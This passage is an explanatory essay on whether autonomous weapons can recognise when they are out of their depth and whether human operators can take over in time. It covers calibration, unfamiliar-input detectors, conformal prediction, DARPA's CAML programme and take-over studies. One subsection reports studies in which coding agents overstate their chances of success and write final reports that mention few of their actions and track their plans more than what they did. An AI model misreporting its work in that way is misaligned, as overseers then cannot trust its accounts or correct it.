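The command's mission statement is mainly about building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and does not mention limits on their use. Many of these systems may have remote pilots, so the plan does not prove that the Pentagon has chosen fixed bounds over handovers. But an operator with more drones has less time for alerts, which makes limits set in advance more attractive. The memo also includes plans for guidance to the services on careers in robotics, which could be a first step towards the certified operators that Deveraux wants. The command would also be an obvious place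 to write the rules for bounds.

### Bounds depend on forecasts

Critics reply that a commander who sets limits has to predict the conditions the weapon will meet, and that fast change makes those predictions unreliable. Snow, a new type of camouflage or an evacuation can make a limit useless even if the weapon stays within it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can fully predict the choices of machine-learning systems before launch. Once an enemy jams a drone, only the inputs from before launch count, and no one can verify what the drone saw or attacked. In this account, the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". Prosecutors would therefore struggle to show that a commander intended a particular death.

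Part of this argument assumes that the weapons adapt in real time, and Trumbull also treats learning after activation as an additional source of uncertainty. The argument is weaker for a drone with fixed software, which does not learn in flight and which engineers can test as often as they like. It still applies, though, because they cannot test the drone in conditions that nobody has thought of.

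Trumbull's comparison with other long-range weapons partly answers the concern that conditions may change after the limits are set, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for a day. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something the limits rely on will change, such as the front line or a school timetable. The chance that the limits are still sound is 98 percent after one hour and about 62 percent (0.98^24) after 24 hours. The hourly risk could be much higher in a fast-moving battle.

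This makes short missions much easier to justify than long ones. A drone that searches one field for 20 minutes, soon after a reconnaissance flight, requires very little guesswork. But the jammed areas far behind the front, where a handover is least likely to work, are also the hardest to scout and take the longest to reach.

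## Whether a system can tell when it is out of its depth

A drone that hands over to a human or aborts when it is unsure needs a measure of its own competence that falls when its accuracy falls. People who want a human to make every lethal decision doubt that a machine can produce such a measure. Engineers have several methods for doing so, which detect different failures.

A trained model gives an answer for any input, which makes it hard to tell when the model is out of its depth. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain this to military readers with a curve that a program has fitted through eleven points. The curve follows the true relationship well where the points are close together, but it can be far off in a wide gap, where no data constrain it. The formula still gives a value there. A model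 far from its training data makes predictions in the same way, "not knowing that it doesn't know". Engineers also normally fix a model's parameters before they deploy it, so a drone that spends a week over a desert does not learn from what it records there.

### The classifier's own confidence

The cheapest signal is the percentage a classifier attaches to its top label. This is useful when a picture resembles two things the classifier knows, such as a lorry under a tarpaulin that could be a tank. To find out how far to trust the percentages, engineers compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort test pictures into groups by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of right answers:

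ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures. Its confidence averages 95 percent on 600 of them, and it gets 92 percent of those right. On another 300, its confidence averages 80 percent and it gets 71 percent right. On the last 100, its confidence averages 55 percent and it gets 60 percent right.

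ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05

On average, stated confidence is off by 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure the direction of the error, so engineers often also report whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

The most relevant recent test uses pictures taken from above. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 encoders, the part of a vision system that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and added a simple classifier to each. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images. The team tested them on four collections of such images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. The classifiers had only seen clean pictures. Their average accuracy fell as follows:

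| Type of damage | Clean pictures | Medium strength | Greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

On clean pictures, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder, and nearly all the errors were overconfidence. Cloud that heavy covers the whole picture, so perhaps nobody could name the scene, but a good competence signal would then have dropped to the level of a guess.

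The usual repair is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide the classifier's raw scores by a number T before converting them to percentages. With T = 2, the raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 from the first section's example give 63 percent tank, 23 percent lorry and 14 percent bus, instead of 84, 11 and 4. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of pictures with known answers. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clean pictures per collection, as a force without snow or cloud data would have to. Fitting T to clean pictures did not correct the percentages under medium cloud, where the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403.

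Lehmann and colleagues also had the classifier decline the tenth of pictures it was least confident about, which is close to a handover. The benefit shrank to nothing as the damage to the pictures got worse, because the classifier gave many wrong answers with high confidence. In the desert or the snow, a drone that relied on confidence alone would hand over the wrong cases.

The encoders that were best calibrated on clean pictures were not reliably the best calibrated under cloud. At medium cloud strength, the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. An armed force that compares models' calibration in clear weather therefore learns almost nothing about which one to trust in cloudy weather. Many buyers could not make even the clear-weather comparison, because none of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that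 the team audited reported a calibration measure.

Other evidence suggests that classifiers can stay fairly well calibrated under distribution shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ordinary photographs. On a fresh set of photographs, ECE was lower than on the original test for the newer models and higher for the older ones. The newer models also stayed fairly well calibrated on a much harder set of natural photographs. These results may differ from those of Lehmann and colleagues because the latter retrained only the simple classifier on top of the encoders, and because a photograph of an unusual dog is a milder change than a satellite image full of cloud. A force would have to measure calibration on its own sensors in the conditions it expects, and would still have no figure for conditions it had not expected.

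### Several models that can disagree

Another approach is to train several models on the same task, each starting from different random settings, and compare their answers. Plentiful training data pushes the models towards the same answer, but they tend to fill gaps differently where data is scarce, so disagreement is a hint that the picture is unfamiliar. Suppose five models put the probability of a tank at 97, 95, 60, 35 and 20 percent. A drone carrying only the first model would report 97 percent, but the average of all five is about 61 percent, and the wide spread is itself a reason to ask a human.

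The method fails when the models all make the same mistake. If no training picture showed a combine harvester, all five may call one a tank. In the satellite test, using groups of five classifiers reduced the ECE under medium cloud, but most of it remained. For one encoder, grouping improved calibration slightly under medium cloud and made it slightly worse under the heaviest cloud.

That was a weak version of the method, though, because the five classifiers all worked from the same encoder's output and so had little room to disagree. Models that use different sensors, such as an infrared camera and a radar, should share fewer blind spots. But they also need more computing power and hardware, which a small drone may not be able to carry.

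Lehmann and colleagues had more success with a different classifier, a Gaussian process, which uses many functions that fit the training data instead of just one. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An armed force might accept that trade-off if it fears overconfidence in bad weather more than inaccurate confidence estimates in good weather.

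### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs ignores the label and measures how far a new picture is from the training pictures. Engineers usually measure this on the encoder's list of numbers, called features, instead of on the raw pixels. For one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the training average. If the average brightness in training was 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a snow scene with a brightness of 160 is six standard deviations away. For many features at once, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

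d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the new picture's feature list, μ is the training average and Σ records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Another method measures the distance to the most similar training pictures. Either way, engineers pick a threshold, for example one that 5 percent of familiar pictures exceed, and the system raises an alert above it.

A detector that uses the encoder's features avoids a weakness of the classifier's percentages, which depend only on the gaps between scores. Lehmann and colleagues think such detectors are more promising than confidence, but leave open whether they would lead to better calibrated predictions. But when they damaged the pictures, the features of the satellite-trained encoders changed less than those of the general-purpose ones, even though accuracy fell about as much. Smaller changes give a detector less signal,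 so detectors may be hardest to build for the encoders that most need them.

A more basic limitation is that unfamiliar input is an unreliable sign of error. A classifier trained on green tanks may still recognise a white one, in which case an alert would waste the operator's time. A bus seen from certain angles can also look so much like the tanks in the training set that the classifier mistakes it for one and raises no alert.

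### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a system processes 10,000 pictures, of which 1 percent are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the familiar ones.

real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of alerts that are real: 95 / 590 = 16 percent

If about one picture in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures will still give five false alerts for every real one. Familiar pictures are so common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alerts. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1 percent without missing more unfamiliar pictures. Usually they can reduce false alarms only by raising the alert threshold, which makes the detector miss more unfamiliar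 pictures.

The alerts are still informative. A picture with an alert is 16 times as likely to be unfamiliar as one drawn at random, and only five of the 9,410 pictures without an alert are unfamiliar. Whether the detector is worth having depends on how much time the operators have to check the 590 alerts.

The arithmetic looks very different once conditions have changed for most of what the system sees:

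| Share of pictures that are unfamiliar | Alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Unfamiliar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 590 | 95 | 16 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 1,400 | 950 | 68 percent | 50 |
| 50 percent | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95 percent | 250 |

A designer can therefore monitor the rate of alerts as well as individual alerts. On a normal day, about 6 of every 100 pictures set off the detector. If snow makes half the pictures unfamiliar, that number rises to about 50. A program that counts alerts would detect the change within the first hundred pictures, as long as they show different scenes rather than successive frames of the same road. A change that affects many pictures is much easier to detect than one strange vehicle on an ordinary day.

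All of this assumes that the 95 percent figure holds in the field. Engineers can measure it only on unfamiliar pictures they have managed to collect, and these may be less unfamiliar than what the system meets in the field.

### A guarantee that lapses

In conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the system gives a set of labels instead of one. Engineers choose how often the set must contain the right label, and the method comes with a mathematical guarantee of that rate.

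First, engineers take n pictures with known answers that the classifier did not train on. For each, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means the classifier found the truth implausible. Second, they choose an acceptable error rate α and set the threshold q at the score whose position, counting up from the smallest, is

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

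With 99 pictures and an error rate of 10 percent, q is the 90th smallest score. Third, for each new picture, the system lists every label y that satisfies

1 − P(y) ≤ q

If q is 0.70, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 30 percent. If the system assigns a picture probabilities of 84 percent for tank, 11 percent for lorry and 4 percent for bus, the list contains only "tank". If the probabilities are 55, 35 and 10 percent, the list contains "tank" and "lorry", and the system could hand the picture to a human because more than one label is on the list.

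The guarantee is

P(true label is in the list) ≥ 1 − α

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 test pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the list contains the true label. The 90 percent chance holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, because a poor classifier gets a higher threshold and longer lists.

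The guarantee is an average over all pictures. Suppose nine pictures in ten show vehicles in the open and the rest show vehicles under nets. If the lists are right for 95 percent of the vehicles in the open but only 45 percent of those under nets, they are still right for 90 percent overall. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90 percent of the one-label lists are right, and those are the lists an autonomous weapon would act on.

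The assumption behind the guarantee fails over a desert because the new pictures no longer come from the same source as the 99 calibration pictures. Their scores are therefore not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The lists leave out labels with less than 30 percent probability, so if the true label falls below that cutoff in 40 percent of desert pictures, the lists contain the right answer only 60 percent of the time. The lists can stay short because an overconfident classifier will still give one wrong label nearly all the probability, so an operator cannot tell from them that the guarantee no longer holds.

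Engineers can restore the guarantee by computing a new threshold from correctly labeled desert pictures. They would need a reconnaissance flight to take the pictures and analysts who can check what the objects were, which is feasible during a campaign of several months but hardly within one engagement.

### DARPA's programme

In January 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to people in plain terms. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy, but fewer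 than 100 attempts.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists contracts worth $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. The plan was for three years of research and a fourth year of demonstrations, some on military platforms. The research company Charles River Analytics also had a contract.

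BAE Systems delivered the first version of its software, MindfuL, in 2020. It compares present conditions with a record of past ones to detect when a machine-learning system enters an environment it was not trained for. The company said the program would produce statements for users. In one sample statement, a vehicle has tried to avoid obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 percent accuracy, and the software recommends manual override. This is very close to the handover in dispute. But with only 100 attempts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent, so such a statement should include a range.

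Planer and Sierchio (2022) report BAE's second-year results in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. Their test system was an image network that estimated a simulated car's distance to obstacles. They generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. The monitoring software then learned which conditions went with good and bad performance. It identified more than 95 percent of the conditions that affected performance. Its performance estimates fell within the expected band 80 percent of the time when it used a simple summary of the conditions, and 99 percent when it used all the available detail.

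These are good results, but the simulator had produced every kind of weather in the test. They show that software can learn that a network does badly in the dark if it has examples of the network operating in the dark. The test didn't cover conditions nobody had thought to simulate.

Other contractors published more limited work. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a program that moved through a simple grid and kept further from obstacles when the floor was slippery. The researchers could recover its strategies just by observing its behaviour. They planned to move on to a vehicle simulator and then to an outdoor robot. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), from SRI, presents ways to group a system's behaviour and find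 the conditions that control its competence.

DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete but gives no results. The U.S. Department of Defense's March 2023 summary, *CAML* (2023), only restates the aims. No final evaluation or account of the planned demonstrations on military platforms appears to be public. The demonstrations may have gone well and stayed secret, or they may never have taken place. Outsiders therefore can't cite CAML as proof that the approach works on a real weapon.

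### Forecasting whether a mission will succeed

A system's confidence about one image doesn't show how likely it is to get a whole task right. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that judges 95 percent of images correctly but needs up to 30 images to cover a large object. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on an object that needs 30 images is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. An operator about to send out a drone would want to know whether the whole mission is likely to succeed.

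Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and their partners have studied how machines can assess their own competence for about a decade, under the name factorized machine self-confidence. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) divide competence into five factors: whether the likely outcomes are good enough, whether the planning method suits the problem, whether the machine's model of the world is valid, whether its goals match the user's intent, and how it has performed in the past. They have worked out the first two in detail and describe the other three as much harder to compute, including the validity of the machine's model, which matters most when conditions change.

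*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, a 2025 paper by Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, partly funded by DARPA, reports a test of whether a simulated aircraft could tell when it was out of its depth. The aircraft was a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. It had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six sites as possible, while saving battery power and staying off the ground. It planned its flight with a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated flights with random controls. The team ran 25 simulated missions in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 metres per second.

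| Average result (standard deviation) | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to the first site | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Sites visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

To turn such results into a competence signal, the team computes a "generalized outcome assessment", or GOA. The operator sets a minimum acceptable result, z*. The formula then weighs the results that meet the minimum against those that fall short, and counts large margins more than small ones:

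U = sum over results z ≥ z* of (z − z* + 1) × P(z)

L = sum over results z < z* of (z* − z) × P(z)

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L)

P(z) is the share of simulated missions that ended with result z. The score runs from −1, when every mission falls short of the minimum, to +1, when every mission meets it.

Suppose the operator wants the drone to visit at least three sites. In an invented set of 25 missions with about the same average and spread as the windy ones, the drone visits four sites in 3 missions, three sites in 12, two sites in 6, one site in 3 and no sites in 1.

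U = (2 × 3 + 1 × 12) / 25 = 0.72

L = (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.60

GOA = (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.72 + 0.60) = 0.09

The drone would report this to the operator as "fair". GOA is not the probability of reaching three sites, which the drone did in 15 of the 25 missions, or 60 percent. The mission with no visits adds three worst-case points, which help lower the score.

In the actual trial, the assessment for three or more sites was "very good" in calm air and about even in wind. For four or more, it was "very bad" in both conditions. For finishing with at least 40 percent of the battery, it was "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. An operator with ten days' training could use assessments like these to decide whether to launch.

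The trial has a serious limitation as evidence for a handover. The researchers put the wind into the simulator and computed the score from the simulated missions, so the score reflects wind that was already in the system's model. If the real wind differs from the forecast, or the simulator models gusts badly, the score will be wrong and the drone will have no sign of the error. The trial also included no live flights to compare with the forecasts.

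The method is also too slow to update its forecast usefully in mid-flight. Simulating the 25 missions took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and the mission itself lasted 60, so a new forecast would arrive when the mission was nearly over. Conlon and colleagues note that ground robots can stop while they reassess, which some of the same researchers tried in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. For now, the method is better suited to deciding whether to launch than to deciding when to hand over to a human during an attack.

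### Language models that rate their own work

Language models can state their confidence when asked. This matters because decision-support tools increasingly use them to summarise intelligence, as in the report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The best evidence on whether their stated confidence is accurate comes from programming, because tests quickly show whether the work was right.

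Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult software repairs. They then asked the same models to estimate the chance of success at different stages. After reviewing the finished work, the models gave these averages:

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
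| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the models how confident they were during a task did little to show whether they would succeed. Confidence fell over the course of 97 percent of Claude's tasks and 71 percent of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. A rule that handed control to a human when confidence fell would have interrupted successful and failing tasks alike. Agreement between models was also unreliable. Before starting, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

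Telling the reviewing model to look for faults, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, however, this mostly lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. Engineers could calibrate the estimates better with a simple statistical correction based on past results, which cut GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

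That correction shows why calibration alone is not enough. GPT's review gave a randomly chosen successful task a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one 58 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Once corrected, such a model might give nearly every task about a 35 percent chance of success. Those estimates would be well calibrated but almost useless for choosing which tasks to give to a human.

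Newer results support this. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested whether models could predict their success on command-line tasks before they began. All were overconfident. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The most overconfident, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated by 38 and 41. The models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rate fell, which resembles what happened to the image classifiers under cloud.

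Training can improve a model's ability to predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. In two text-based game worlds, the model got better at telling early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It did not get better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. If this carried over to targeting, a tool might learn to report that it is poor at identifying vehicles in snow, but not that it has misidentified a particular vehicle. A commander could use the general warning to assign work, but a handover in the middle of an engagement needs something closer to a warning about the particular vehicle.

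Staff should also be careful with a model's account of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared 5,115 final reports by coding agents with automatic logs of the agents' actions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. An intelligence officer who wants to know whether a model checked a second source would do better to look at the log.

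### Failures the model cannot register

Engineers can already detect large changes that affect most of what a sensor records, such as snow, darkness, a damaged camera or a new viewing angle. For General Simpson's experimental targeting model, a program that compared the sensor's angle with the angles in the training data would have raised an alarm without examining any images. Checks like this need few resources, and a force can run them before relying on anything more elaborate.

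A single unfamiliar object in a familiar scene is harder for a system to flag. Checking whether several models disagree, or using a detector for unfamiliar inputs, will catch some of these cases but also raise many false alarms. Nobody can reliably estimate the catch rate for objects on which no one has yet collected data. The rate is even less certain when an enemy may be trying to make the system confidently wrong.

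Other errors can occur even when the model correctly recognises what it sees. A classifier can identify an army lorry but miss that it is carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital. It can match a building to the coordinates in a database when the database is out of date, as it was in Minab. In both cases the picture is clear, the object is familiar and all the models agree, so every signal in this section would show high competence.

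For old records, a useful signal has to come from the date. If a share r of comparable sites changes use each year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is

(1 − r)^t

If 2 percent of sites changed each year (an invented figure), a seven-year-old record would have about an 87 percent chance of still being right, even if the image model's confidence is 99 percent. To estimate the real rate, a force would have to go back over old target lists and count how many of the sites had changed.

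## Whether a human can take over in time and decide better

A handover helps only if the person taking over decides better than the machine. In the earlier example, the handover cut errors from 112 to 56 because the analyst judged about 88 percent of the 200 unfamiliar objects correctly, compared with about 60 percent for the machine. The example assumed that the analyst was alert, had enough time and did not lean on the machine's answer.

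Suppose the analyst copies the machine's answer half the time. Accuracy on the 200 objects is then

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.74

and the total rises to 84 errors. If haste cuts the analyst's accuracy to 55 percent, the total is 122, and the force would have done better to leave the machine alone. Supporters of human control and supporters of fixed limits both doubt that someone who has been watching a screen for hours can do much better than this.

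### How monitoring wears people down

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails, so the operator gets the hardest cases and hardly any practice. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most reliable systems, which need their operators least often, may require the most spending on training.

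Attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, to find out why radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour.

In Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made route decisions in a simulated driving task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, then had to decide alone when the system failed. Those who had let the system make every decision took longer than those who had worked by hand throughout. They had noticed the facts on the screen about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. These effects were smaller in people who had kept a share of the decisions. Researchers call this difficulty in taking over the out-of-the-loop problem, and it counts against any arrangement in which the operator does nothing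 until the alert sounds.

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine work but made failures harder to handle. The difficulty increased most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For targeting software, that is roughly the step from drawing a box around a vehicle to recommending a strike on it.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose a skill within months of starting to use AI for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths on the video. When 19 experienced doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign the AI at random, so other changes may explain part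 of the drop. The study is still relevant to military AI because drone analysts do a similar task, looking for small targets in moving video.

Some abilities last longer than others. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A handover in targeting depends far more on this kind of thinking than on manual skill.

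A reliable system can make it harder for a human to take over well. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed an aid's bad advice more often when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose system hands over a decision once a month may be less ready than one whose mediocre system does so every hour.

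### Measured take-over times

Most measurements of take-over time come from automated cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) collected 129 studies and found an average of just under 3 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to about 20. Many of the short times come from simulators in which the driver had to avoid an obstacle immediately.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over from an automated car when they felt ready, at motorway speed and with nothing in the way. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and the slowest took about 26. Drivers who had been reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds, and the slowest took about 21.

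A designer has to plan for people who take over slowly, because take-over times are usually mostly short, with a long tail of slower ones. The table uses an invented distribution of that shape (log-normal, with a median of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale).

| Time allowed | Share of people not yet ready |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds (the median) | 50 percent |
| 6.8 seconds (the mean) | 40 percent |
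| 10 seconds | 15 percent |
| 15 seconds | 3 percent |
| 20 seconds | 1 percent |

A weapon that allowed the average time would reach its safe default before four operators in ten had answered.

These figures also mostly record when a driver touched the wheel or the brake, which can be well before the driver understands the traffic. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. Those with 5 seconds reacted faster but drove worse. Drivers studied by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people clips of traffic and had them rebuild the scene from memory. People placed the other cars more accurately as clips lengthened to between 7 and 12 seconds, with no improvement after that, but their estimates of the cars' speed were still improving at 20 seconds. So a person may see where things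 are well before they can tell what those things are doing, which an operator needs to know to judge whether an aircraft is attacking.

In aviation, an optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots could take over contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this and respond within 4 seconds. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

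Even several minutes may be too little time for a crew that doesn't understand the situation. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off because the readings disagreed, which is how a system should respond to a competence signal. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and within about a minute the aircraft stalled. By then the speed readings had returned, and the stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

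Surprise seems to account for much of this. In 2013 Casner and colleagues had 18 airline pilots deal with emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded promptly when a problem came up the way it did in their regular training, but their responses were slower and far more varied when the same problem came unannounced. This gives some support to Horvitz and colleagues' warning that people may freeze at a sudden handover, though many of the pilots did act, but did the wrong thing.

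Taking over a weapon probably takes at least as long as taking over a car. Drivers have years of practice and need only avoid hitting something, whereas a weapons operator has to identify an object, consider who is near it and decide whether an attack is lawful. However, a drone operator often has more time available than a driver at motorway speed, because the drone can circle for several minutes without firing. There appears to be no public study of take-over times among people operating real weapons, so a commander who relies on a figure of a few seconds is using one measured on a different and easier task.

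### What people do with a machine's stated confidence

Researchers have also tested displays that show people how sure the machine is. These displays generally lead people to follow the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong, but there is less evidence that they make people better at the task itself.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, ran the experiment closest to testing a live competence signal. They gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that advised them on icing, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who picks the wrong one may stall. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw live confidence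 had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

That last result matters for handovers because a display can keep people willing to change course as well as tell them whom to believe. But the pilots were instructors who expected icing in the experiment and met it repeatedly, while an operator in a war may go weeks between real alerts.

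In an earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display that described the icing, and nine had a "command" display that prescribed a response. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

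*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises similar experiments by Canadian researchers using simulated infantry combat. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a rifle-mounted device that sends out a laser query, which a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade whose transponder has failed, so the lack of an answer is only a partly reliable sign of an enemy.

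The team used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell friend from enemy from how readily they shoot. The first quantity is called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A soldier who shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends has a d′ of about 2. So does one who shoots 50 percent of enemies and 2 percent of friends. They are equally good at telling enemies from friends, but the second is much more cautious.

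A soldier should be more cautious about shooting when the device is less reliable. If 80 percent of the figures that don't answer the device are enemies, the odds that such a figure is not an enemy are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If only 67 percent are enemies, the odds are 0.33/0.67, or about 0.5. The soldier should then require visual evidence twice as strong before shooting, regardless of how they weigh shooting a non-enemy against failing to shoot an enemy. A soldier who adjusts by about this much is relying on the device appropriately.

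People in the first experiment were poor at estimating the device's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the device appropriately. Knowing the figure doesn't improve anyone's eyesight, so reliance can improve while skill stays the same. A later experiment by Neyedli and colleagues compared ways of displaying the figure. Sensitivity rose when the display used a symbol that faded as reliability fell, and people relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both its answer and the reliability of that answer.

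In these experiments the researchers set the reliability themselves, so the figure they disclosed was correct, but nobody could give soldiers the true figure in the desert or under heavy cloud.

### Following a label that is wrong

Two larger experiments, designed mainly to study automation bias, show how people respond to unsupported claims of competence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the analyst or algorithm either as extensively tested for these conditions or as still in testing.

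People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. The aid was right in a random half of the cases, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, and people switched to the aid's answer in nearly half of those disagreements. They had some reason to switch, because they had been right only 53 percent of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than chance.

Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points. Switching varied more with people's background in AI. Those with a moderate background were the most likely to switch on an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

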